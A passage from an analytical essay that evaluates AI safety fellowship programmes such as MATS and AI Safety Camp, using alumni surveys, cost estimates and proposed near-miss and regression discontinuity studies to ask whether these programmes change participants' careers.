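These results come mainly from the life sciences, where researchers have established employers and journals. A virologist who moves from dengue to simian immunodeficiency virus keeps the same department and probably the same promotion committee. An economist who moves into a field with no departments has to convince colleagues that the new work counts as economics, or find another employer. Getting academics to move into a young field could therefore take even more money than Myers estimated. It could also take less, since a theorist doesn't have to replace a laboratory. People with poor prospects in their current field may need no extra money at all. Wilhelm Wundt, for example, left physiology, which was crowded, for philosophy.

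The recovery in stem cell research depended on other institutions that wanted the work done. A small field that lost its main funder would have few wealthy universities or foreign laboratories to turn to, so it would probably take longer to recover. Its researchers might also find it harder than NIH grantees do to return to their old subjects, especially after years away, so some would stay in the field and others would leave research altogether.

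The effect of losing a leader could differ even more. Outsiders entered the fields of stars who had died because those fields had good problems and places to publish. If Max Delbrück had died in 1944, few outsiders would have been ready to take over phage research. Losing its leader is probably a greater risk to a very young field than being dominated by one, and the balance changes as the field grows.

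These studies would be difficult even to repeat in a young field. Myers could compare scientists' work with funding calls because medicine has a settled vocabulary, and Furman and colleagues could trace stem cell research because nearly everyone cited the same few papers. Researchers in a new field may use several names for one idea and publish much of their work outside journals, so a study of whether they stayed in the field will have to track them by name.

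## What AI safety programmes report about their alumni

AI safety programmes know who their alumni are, so they can follow people whom a search of journals would miss. Several have asked alumni where they work and what the programme did for them, and one outsider has looked up hundreds of former fellows online. The results are fairly good evidence of where alumni go, but much weaker evidence of where they would have gone without the programme.

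### How MATS works

Most of the data come from the mentoring programme MATS, and many other programmes work in a similar way. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) covers free programmes that take outside applicants and have a set cohort, curriculum or mentorship. According to the map, they usually run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly.

According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions that reads like internal work, about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 got offers, or roughly one in 18. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the others, and the top 600 or so went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. For applicants who wanted to do experimental work, the score was

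score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

Here R is research skill, T is technical ability and S is soft skills. MATS multiplied R by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the work they had applied to do, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. On a ten-point scale, two applicants with research skills of 8 could therefore differ by 0.50 × 8 × (1.0 − 0.6), or 1.6 points, because one had more closely related experience. This is a sensible way to find people who will do good research within a few months, but it also favours people who were already near the field and were most likely to have entered it without help.

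Mentors volunteer their time and make the final decision on which fellows they take. Fellows get a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and a place to work alongside the rest of the cohort. The main programme lasts a few months, and some fellows then get an extension to continue their projects.

### What alumni said in 2024

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (October 2024), MATS's fullest survey, covered its first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 alumni (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or control (limiting the harm from systems that don't).

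A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, so the 78% represents 56 people known to be still in the field. The true share would be 36% if everyone who did not respond had left, and 90% if they had all stayed. The real figure is presumably somewhere between, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the 78% may be too high.

The 78% also combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship with the 29% who were doing research independently, which often means living on short grants. One alumnus had applied for safety jobs for years and now found it too stressful to work from grant to grant. Independent researchers add to the field's work, but an evaluator who cares about durability should count them separately, as MATS does. Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave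 details had accepted an offer.

Fellows seem to have valued their peers at least as much as mentorship. Asked which parts of the programme had helped, 82% called their peers the most valuable part or a significant part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Mentors with little time or experience helped the least. Sixty-three percent of fellows had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 15% had made none of the connections the survey asked about.

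This result differs from that of CeMENT, the two-day workshop for economists, whose participants hardly ever wrote papers together. MATS fellows share an office for months, and sociologists of science would expect sustained contact to produce stronger ties. But MATS asked alumni whether they had met a collaborator and did not count joint papers, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Also, 46% of the alumni said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators.

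MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had harmed them, a question few programmes seem to ask. One person thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another had strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while. A third came away feeling out of place in the field and less interested in it. People like the third are probably the hardest to reach with an alumni survey, so the survey likely undercounts this kind of harm.

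Some funders would also count alumni who went to work on making AI systems more capable as a loss. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents had done so, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, after finding that two of the original five had not finished the programme in time to be included and two more had answered the survey late. Counting the late answers would make it three people out of 74, or 4.1%. The correction was careful, but percentages based on so few people can change a lot when one or two are reclassified.

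### Papers and organisations that might not have existed

The survey's most quoted findings are that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a LessWrong post, and that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

"Possibly" and "probably" cover a wide range of probabilities. If half of the 78% chose each answer, and "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, then the expected share of publications that would not have happened is 0.39 × 20% + 0.39 × 70%, or about 35%. MATS would have done better to report the two answers separately.

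The question is also too easy to answer yes to. Almost no paper written with a MATS mentor would exist without MATS, just as a paper written in another job would not exist without that job. But the researcher might have written a different paper, perhaps on the same subject. A more informative question would be whether alumni would have published any safety research of similar quality by then without MATS.

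Founders' statements are better evidence, since they concern whole organisations and founders know their own plans. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how a model's inner structure develops during training, thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. Organisations are probably harder to replace than individual researchers, so one organisation like Apollo might justify many fellowships that changed nothing.

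AI Safety Camp also has a claim to Apollo. Its organisers list two Apollo founders among the camp's alumni, and in Holton and Yagudin's survey of the camp, respondents named Apollo as a later project with people they had met there. If the founders needed both programmes, each programme can truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without it, and a funder who adds up their achievements will count Apollo twice.

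### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. Of these, 32 said the programme had given them greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. The commentary beside these figures describes skill as less important than connections and credentials, but alumni named skill most often. Skill also came first in the 2024 survey, in which 49% said MATS had helped them in job applications by increasing their skills and 38% by giving them credentials employers recognise.

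The commentary's view still has some merit. Alumni named a résumé or a reference 51 times in total, and both help to convince an employer. The survey can't show how often these credentials merely helped one good applicant get a job over another, but they make up a sizeable part of what alumni value.

The same analysis contains employment figures that are best ignored. Of the 106 respondents whose cohort was known, about 95% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. Both figures can be right only if most of these respondents worked somewhere that counted as both. In the most recent cohort, all 18 respondents supposedly worked at a frontier lab, which is very hard to believe. The commentary puts the share working at AI safety organisations between 50% and a little over 80%.

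The publication figures are more plausible. About 64% of respondents had published since MATS, ranging from a third of the newest cohort to everyone in two small older cohorts. The analysis counts blank answers as "no", which would make this figure too low, but by its own account successful and enthusiastic alumni were much more likely to respond. It sensibly describes the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

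### Following alumni without asking them

Public career records don't depend on who answers a survey. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, the governance programme GovAI and the journalism programme Tarbell. About 80% of alumni still seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay estimated that about 30 others (roughly 4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside explicitly safety-focused teams.

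Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without a formal definition of AI safety work, and calls it directional. The data include only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field, for example to return to banking, might well omit it, so the share is probably somewhat too high. The figure is still a useful check on the 2024 MATS survey, because it comes from a different source with different faults and nearly matches the survey's result. Most alumni of these programmes probably stay in the field, at least for the first few years.

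Clay also found that 139 of the 647 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so at least 13 did both. Alumni of ERA, a research fellowship for junior researchers, were the most likely to go on to another fellowship, at 20%, compared with 7% of MATS alumni.

Clay thought this rather inefficient, since none of the nine programmes is meant to prepare people for the others. A reader replied that some people need six months of support to change careers where others need three. That seems fair, and a second fellowship may teach different skills. But repeat fellowships lead to double counting when programmes are evaluated, because each programme reports the person's eventual job as its own result. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, even lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone. If 100 researchers each attended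 two programmes and then found jobs, the programmes would report 200 placements in total.

Clay calls the counterfactual question the "Golden Egg" and has asked for help with it. Several fellowship leaders said they wanted the answer too. When ERA published profiles of its alumni, it said they were not meant as proof of impact and that it might publish a separate internal evaluation.

### Two assessments that count costs

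Holton and Yagudin went further than these surveys and tried to estimate how many people AI Safety Camp had brought into the field. Their estimates vary more than tenfold depending on the method.

| Way of counting new researchers | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same people, if nobody who ignored the survey changed course | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
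| Tracked participants who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Those among the 21 with no earlier research experience in the area | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

Holton and Yagudin based their range of 5–10% on the last method and had 70% confidence in it. Another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them but that they were already heading for safety research. If respondents had been asked only whether the camp had influenced them, these eight would have answered much like the four for whom it was decisive.

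They estimated the cost of a new researcher by dividing the camp's planned yearly budget by the number of new researchers among 100 participants. The estimates ranged from $6,000 each, if a $60,000 budget produced ten, to $60,000 each, if a $300,000 budget produced five, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. By comparison, they estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, paid about $53,000 a year to people who were learning new skills and about $80,000 a year to support a researcher.

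The low cost is impressive, but it leaves out whatever other programmes spent on the same people and assumes that nobody equally good would otherwise have done their later jobs. If only 40% of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone weaker or to no one, as in the first section's hypothetical programme, the middle estimates rise to $30,000 and $75,000 per net addition. Those costs would still be low if the researchers were good, but Holton and Yagudin could not assess the quality of their work.

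The study was not fully independent either. Two directors of Arb Research, the firm the camp hired, had attended the camp, and they and the organisers commented on the draft. Holton did the investigation separately and was surprised to find several clear changes of direction, having expected virtually everybody to be on their way into the field already. The result is a little more credible because it went against Holton's expectation.

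ML4Good published an assessment of its own bootcamps in 2026. They last eight days, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. For each bootcamp, ML4Good receives 130–150 applications, interviews about 40 people and admits around 20. In the assessment, it reported a response rate, tried to account for alumni who did not respond and calculated a full cost per outcome. It chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the bootcamps took place. It had no comparison group but said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

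An average bootcamp has cost about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. If one participant in 20 changes career because of it, each change costs €30,000, and if one in five does, it costs €7,500. The cost per outcome depends far more on how many people the bootcamp influenced than on how accurate the €1,500 figure is. Participants' own impressions are a weak basis for estimating how many were influenced.

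### What 17 programmes had published

The 2026 audit mentioned in the first section shows that even this much detail is rare. It covered 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and ERA, but not ML4Good.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
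| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Warnings about method beside its main figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Some of the strongest claims came with the least evidence. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and had raised $35 million, said that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. MATS and ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning for safety researchers, published proper reports, with more modest figures and some account of their limits. A funder who compared only the percentages would therefore favour the programmes that had explained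 theirs least.

None of the 17 had published anything on whether employers could have found someone equally good. The audit found that only the careers charity 80,000 Hours had come close to addressing this. It had noted 15 cases in which it suggested someone the employer had not otherwise been considering, and the employer hired them.

The auditor, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, used AI to gather the programmes' claims and then checked each figure against its source. The audit covers only public information, so a programme with good private data looks the same in it as one with none. The auditor also found that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details, and cited AI Safety Camp, which had little money and paid for an outside assessment. A MATS staff member replied that the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise funds,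 and that richer programmes had less incentive to do so. This explanation is believable but hardly excuses those programmes, since it implies that programmes will evaluate themselves properly only when their funders insist.

### Alumni who would have come unpaid

In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part unpaid.

People willing to do months of full-time research unpaid must already badly want to work on the subject. Many of them would presumably have kept trying if MATS had rejected them, perhaps by applying to another programme, working with a professor or writing alone. Their later success would then be partly a selection effect, and the auditor worried that MATS might be reporting this effect as a result of its training.

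The 30% figure suggests selection but doesn't measure it. Someone may offer to work unpaid because they expect a mentor and a cohort to help them enormously, much as students pay for a degree. Answers also depend on savings as well as motivation, since a person with rich parents can say yes more easily than an equally keen person with rent to pay. The question also doesn't directly show what the other 70% would have done, and some of them might have found a different paid route into the field.

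The clearest result is that the stipend made no difference to whether about 22 of the 72 respondents took part, though it may have mattered a great deal to the others. MATS cannot easily limit the stipend to those who need it, because applicants would soon learn to say they do. But an evaluator should be wary of attributing alumni careers to the stipend, and could ask equally motivated applicants who were rejected what they did next.

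### Speed and screening

In a reply to the audit, the MATS staff member wrote that the programme's main goal is to move talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. MATS therefore deliberately chooses the strongest applicants, including people who might have entered the field anyway. The staff member added that fellows with a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, would presumably take it, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige.

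That is a fair argument that MATS was the best option most fellows had when they joined, but it doesn't show how long they would have waited for another good one. The programme adds far less if that wait would usually have been three months than if it would have been two years.

MATS's main claim is that it speeds up careers, but its published evidence for this is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average and the second three and a half, the mean gain was about 1.4 months per respondent. This probably understates the effect on publications, because alumni who thought their paper would never have appeared without MATS could not give a number of months. The survey figures also measure only the timing of papers, not career progress.

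Other defenders of the programmes said that they help employers screen applicants. A safety organisation with few staff may get hundreds of applications, and it can use places on competitive fellowships to decide whom to look at first. On this view, some of what looks like a selection effect is a service to employers. The auditor agreed that the service was real, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without it.

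Screening alone would not justify the whole expense, however, because a programme could test applicants and pass the best names to employers without paying for months of research. A mentor who has worked with someone for those months can tell an employer much more than a test can, and 21 alumni in the 2025 survey named such a reference as a benefit. Its value depends on how often employers would otherwise have hired someone worse, and nobody has published that figure either.

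Better evidence may exist in private. According to the MATS staff member, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but has never released the results. The staff member expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees, and thought Coefficient Giving's staff might judge this work better than an outside evaluator, because the value of safety research is hard to assess without technical knowledge. The auditor replied that a grantmaker looks for the best available grants, which is related to measuring what a programme caused but is a different task.

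Unpublished evaluations may have guided Coefficient Giving's own grants well, but smaller donors can't use them to choose between programmes, and outsiders can't check whether the investigators looked at rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving has said that the careers organisations applying to it for funding track their outcomes in very different ways, and that it is considering a project to set clearer standards. MATS is preparing a new analysis of its impact.

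## How the missing comparison could be made, and the objections to making it

AI safety programmes already have most of what is needed for a fair comparison. They reject most applicants, usually after scoring them, and keep their contact details. The auditor therefore proposed a near-miss study like those on research grants.

An evaluator would use stored scores from past rounds to identify applicants on either side of the cutoff, then check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publication would be the secondary outcome. Most of this information is in LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. Since MATS says its main aim is speed, the auditor also suggested comparing how long each group took to get a first job in the field.

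A reader of the audit pointed out that a programme could run such a study privately and publish it only if the results were good. To rule this out, the evaluator should publish the outcome definitions and planned analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the data. Whoever classifies the careers should not know who got in. Many fellows list the fellowship on their profile, so someone else would have to remove it first. Rejected applicants may be harder to find online, so the plan should include a rule for people with no profile.

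Consent is the most awkward part, because people gave their details for admissions decisions, not for research. The auditor thinks a programme needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in using the data, and that analysts should not see names or report on individuals. Asking for fresh consent would bring back much of the bias of an alumni survey. For future rounds, a checkbox on the application form would be enough to get consent.

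### Whether luck decides who gets in

Near-miss comparisons are most convincing when the people just above and just below the cutoff differ mainly by luck. The post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* cites an anonymous senior researcher who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37, and most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

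If the changes were independent, roughly normal and unrelated to the first rating, someone who started half a point ahead of another person would still be ahead about 60% of the time, and someone who started three points ahead about 94% of the time. So first impressions could separate strong candidates from weak ones but were not much better than chance at ranking people with similar ratings. However, the researcher guessed the early ratings afterwards, and an assessor learns less from a single meeting than from a full application.

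Better data come from 31 analyses that MATS (2026) appears to have made of its own selection process, including the admissions figures in the previous section. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests whether applicants with higher scores were more likely to appear on a mentor's ranked list. Among applicants for experimental work who reached the stage of applying to mentors, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

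The score also has no clear lower cutoff. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile at this stage, on the grounds that they have no real chance. But its table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the applicants who scored in the lowest tenth, 7% of those in the next tenth and 30% of those in the tenth after that. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed about a quarter of the people mentors ranked.

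Some of those low scorers had reached the mentors by special routes. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked five of the 14 people who advanced because of a strong coding test, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced in the normal way.

That last figure is a problem for the auditor's plan, at least at MATS, where the score determines who reaches the mentors, not who gets a place. Suppose one in 20 applicants just above the score cutoff gets a place, and nobody just below it does. If the fellowship raised a person's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only one point. An evaluator should instead use the mentors' lists and compare the last people to get offers with the first to miss out, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grants. The 63 or so people MATS put on its waiting list in summer 2026 would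 make a natural comparison group, though some may have got in later.

Nobody has tested whether a mentor's first reserve would have done as well as the last person chosen. The closest evidence is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which covers three cohorts with 55 to 67 fellows each. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three cohorts exceeded that. Its conclusion that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork" still seems fair.

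MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS in all three cohorts but were almost unrelated to how mentors later rated them. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the overall application score was also nearly unrelated to results on a five-hour engineering test used by Anthropic and OpenAI (a correlation of 0.05 among 87 people).

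All these fellows and test-takers had already passed several rounds of selection, so scores look less useful than they would across all applicants. This matters less for a near-miss study, where the question is whether anyone can tell similar people apart. But mentors also have interviews and work tests, and may notice things the scores miss, so the evaluator should check whether the two groups had similar publications and experience when they applied. Earlier publications matter most, since MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that they helped predict later ones.

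### How many people a study would need

Researchers usually plan a study so that it has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains these conventions. For a lottery that splits applicants into two equal groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

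n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who end up working in the field, and the two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and the 80%. If 50% of the rejected and 60% of the admitted work in AI safety, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388 and 93.

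A regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomised trial. Because a cutoff score decides who is admitted, the analysis has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, David McKenzie gives the sample-size multiplier as 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the score and admission. The multiplier is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff and 4 if they are spread evenly around it. The US Institute of Education Sciences found a similar multiplier of three to four in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*.

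These multipliers hold only if the analyst can use every applicant. In practice, analysts discard people far from the cutoff, whose outcomes are of little use for estimating the jump at the cutoff. Allowing for this, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) found that a regression discontinuity study needs 9 to 17 times as many people as a randomised trial. The study needs even more people if the programme makes exceptions to its cutoff.

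| Share working in the field, rejected and admitted | Total people, lottery | Total people, discontinuity using all applicants (2.75–4 times) | Total people, discontinuity using those near the cutoff (9–17 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 3,120 | 8,600–12,500 | 28,000–53,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 770 | 2,100–3,100 | 6,900–13,100 |
| 50% and 70% | 180 | 500–720 | 1,600–3,100 |

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people per round, ARENA takes 30, and MATS takes about 120, so no single round is large enough. If MATS compared its 63 waitlisted applicants with the 63 people who only just got offers, and treated the two groups as interchangeable, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 points or more. Detecting the 17-point effect that Azoulay and colleagues found for research training at the NIH would take about 128 people in each group, or two rounds. Detecting a ten-point effect would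 take about six rounds.

Those sample sizes are manageable, but they assume a lottery. An evaluator can use them only if luck decides who gets in near the cutoff. Otherwise, the evaluator has to fit the trend lines and find several times as many people. How noisy the selection is is therefore worth testing before collecting any outcomes. One simple test is to compare two reviewers' scores for the same application.

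The auditor recommended pooling data from several programmes. The evaluator would convert each applicant's score to its distance from that programme's cutoff, then compare applicants within the same round. Pooling would estimate the average effect of AI safety fellowships but would not show which ones work. Every programme would also have to define success the same way, and someone would have to identify people who applied to several programmes.

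Discontinuity studies can be accurate. Gelman (2018) discusses a paper by Chaplin and colleagues that checked the method against randomised trials in 15 studies and found that it performed well where it made sense to use it. But Louie, Rhoads and Mark (2016) warn in *Challenges to using the regression discontinuity design in educational evaluations* that a small discontinuity study may produce nothing useful, and they advise building a lottery into the design where possible.

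### The nearest precedent

James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024) made the closest attempt so far, using EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference they helped to organise for people interested in effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later, asked the same questions of people who had heard about it but did not attend, and compared how much each group had changed.

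Seventy-eight people completed both surveys. Fodor and Tidmarsh found no convincing effect on any of 20 measures, including friendships in the movement, volunteering and job applications. Donations differed, but mainly because some people in the comparison group gave once a year, just before the first survey.

They argued that the survey could have detected an effect because it had detected differences between the groups at the start. But those differences were very large. Attendees began with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, and the others with 4.9. A reader calculated that the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a small but possibly worthwhile effect, and would have needed around 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. The result is decent evidence against big changes in most attendees, but little evidence about smaller ones.

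The study cost about A$10,000 and shows that volunteers can collect a comparison group. The choice of group matters because the people who did not attend appear to have been older and more often in professional jobs than those who did. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that a larger conference could admit half of about 60 borderline applicants by lottery. That would remove the differences, but with 30 people in each group, the organisers could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 82%.

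### Mentors, lotteries and short timelines

A reader with experience of global health research urged MATS to go further and fill one round by lottery from its best applicants. The MATS staff member who had replied to the audit objected that the best mentors, who are unpaid, want only the best applicants, and that strong mentors are much harder to find than strong fellows. A lottery that drove away a few of those mentors could easily do more harm than the evidence was worth.

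These objections don't apply to a retrospective study, which needs only a mentor's old rankings. A smaller lottery might also be acceptable, used only when a mentor can't choose between two applicants for one place. If this happened 30 times a round, three rounds would be enough to detect a 20-point effect. CeMENT's organisers likewise drew lots only within each research area.

Some readers thought it unfair for the top applicant to lose a place by chance. Others replied that the ranking among the best applicants is mostly noise, and that a programme could explain the rules in advance and give those not chosen a certificate showing they had qualified. This reply is more persuasive for borderline applicants than for the few whom every mentor wants. Another reader proposed assigning people at random to one programme or another, which would compare the programmes without leaving anyone out.

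The MATS staff member also argued that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters and waiting 6 to 18 months for results would take too long. That is a reasonable argument against weakening a cohort for an experiment. It does not apply to old data, because anyone who got a decision by mid-2025 had reached the 18-month mark by December 2026. If time is short, it is also worse to spend the next two years on a programme that adds little.

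One reader thought programmes should assume they work, pick a short-term measure of performance and hire someone good to improve it. But programmes can most easily improve a measure such as the share of alumni with jobs by admitting people who would have got jobs anyway.

### The few people who may matter most

Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for bootcamps such as ML4Good's raised a better objection. A bootcamp may admit 15 people, but the organisers run it mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 together. In a 2023 discussion, MATS staff likewise thought it plausible that one to five fellows accounted for most of a cohort's impact. A near-miss study compares the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it doesn't measure the bootcamp's effect on the top three.

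The auditor replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to enter the field unaided, so a programme may change their careers least. This is plausible, but even a small change in a very productive career is valuable. Suppose each of the top three would do ten times as much useful research as any of the other 12. If the bootcamp raised the other 12 people's chances of working in the field by 20 percentage points, it would add the equivalent of 2.4 ordinary researchers (12 × 0.2). Raising the top three's chances by only eight points would add the same amount (3 × 10 × 0.08).

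Organisers may not know who the top three are. The senior researcher's two best people had not stood out at first. Beth Barnes, who went on to run the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, thinks they probably missed the usual standard on the coding test for a bootcamp that took them anyway. If such cases are common, some future leaders are close to the cutoff. The person who rates bootcamp applicants disagreed and could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth, though in a bootcamp of 15 the bottom tenth is only one or two people.

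Even if a near-miss study included a few future leaders, it would count each as one person with a job, like everyone else. It would therefore be a poor basis for closing a programme, as the grant studies are.

Strong applicants who miss out for reasons unrelated to their ability would be better evidence. For example, three mentors' groups dropped out before or during MATS's summer 2026 round. If a mentor withdraws after choosing fellows, the later careers of any who can't find another place would show what strong applicants do without the programme. There would be very few of them in any year, so this would produce case histories more than statistics.

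### Applicants who try again

Rejected applicants often reapply, and some join a different programme. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of MATS applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The comparison group would therefore include people who later got much the same training, which would make the programme look less effective.

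If a fellowship has a 20-point effect and 30% of the rejected applicants later do it or something equivalent, the measured difference shrinks to 14 points. An evaluator who knows that percentage can recover the 20 points by dividing 14 by 0.7, as Ginther and colleagues did in effect for CeMENT. But the study would need about 190 people in each group to detect a 14-point difference, roughly twice as many as for a 20-point one. Leaving out everyone who tried again would be worse, because they are probably among the keenest and most able of the rejected applicants.

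Whether to make the correction depends on what the funder needs to know. A donor deciding whether to fund one programme wants to know what it adds when applicants have alternatives, so the 14-point figure is the right one. A large funder that pays for most of the alternatives should be more interested in the 20-point figure.

Rejection can also bias the result the other way. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions several people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme turned them down. Without the programme, they would not have been rejected, and some might have carried on. A near-miss study would count their departure as a benefit of the programme. Recording who applied again, and when, would give some idea of how often this happens.

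### Asking employers

A near-miss study can't measure displacement, and employers are the only people who can say much about it.

The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the chosen person had not applied, such as hiring the runner-up, advertising again or leaving the post empty. An evaluator could also collect records of how long posts stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each kind of job. The first section's test for a placement requires that the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good, and the managers' answers would show how many of the jobs that went to programme alumni meet that requirement.

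Managers will tend to think they chose well. If MATS can't reliably rank people within its top fifth, a manager who has interviewed two finalists probably can't be very confident that the second was worse. Asking managers before the new employee starts would at least prevent hindsight from affecting their answers, and scores written down before the offer would be better than memories. The evaluator should then find out what the runners-up did next. If most of them had a similar job in AI safety within a few months, the field lost little when they came second. If many left the field, the alumni who beat them added less than their programmes report.

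The closest thing to such a study is a set of 23 interviews that MATS conducted with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS described the results as impressions, not a quantitative study. In April 2026, Weronika Żurek collected everything available on AI safety hiring for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and found many gaps and often only outdated or unreliable sources. Żurek has asked employers to share their hiring data for a follow-up.

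## Whether the AI safety field can absorb the people it trains

The gaps in the hiring data matter more now than a few years ago because AI safety programmes have grown much faster than any count of AI safety jobs. A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can supervise, employ and put to useful work. If AI safety has reached that limit, more fellowships will mostly change who gets the jobs.

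### Fellows and openings

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. Kairos runs training programmes and supports university groups, and Constellation hosts AI safety researchers and fellows in Berkeley. They also counted roughly seven fellowships for people who don't do research, such as managers and organisers, with around 300 fellows in total.

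Applications to these programmes have also grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. Applications to SPAR, a large research training programme that Kairos runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. MATS has more suitable applicants than places. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentors ranked 189 applicants in summer 2026, but only 126 got offers.

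In the LinkedIn data in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 12% of fellows had done an earlier fellowship and 11% went on to another. The 11% figure is probably too low, because the data include current participants, who have had no time to start another. If about 12% of the 2026 fellows have done a fellowship before, about 1,750 to 2,200 of them are newcomers.

Counts of jobs are much rougher, and they disagree.

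| Count | Date | People | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI safety organisations | September 2025 | About 1,100 | Leaves out many academics and company staff |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | March 2026 | About 373 | No published definition of a safety role |
| Everyone in the field | April 2026 | "A few thousand" researchers and a few hundred others | An informal estimate |

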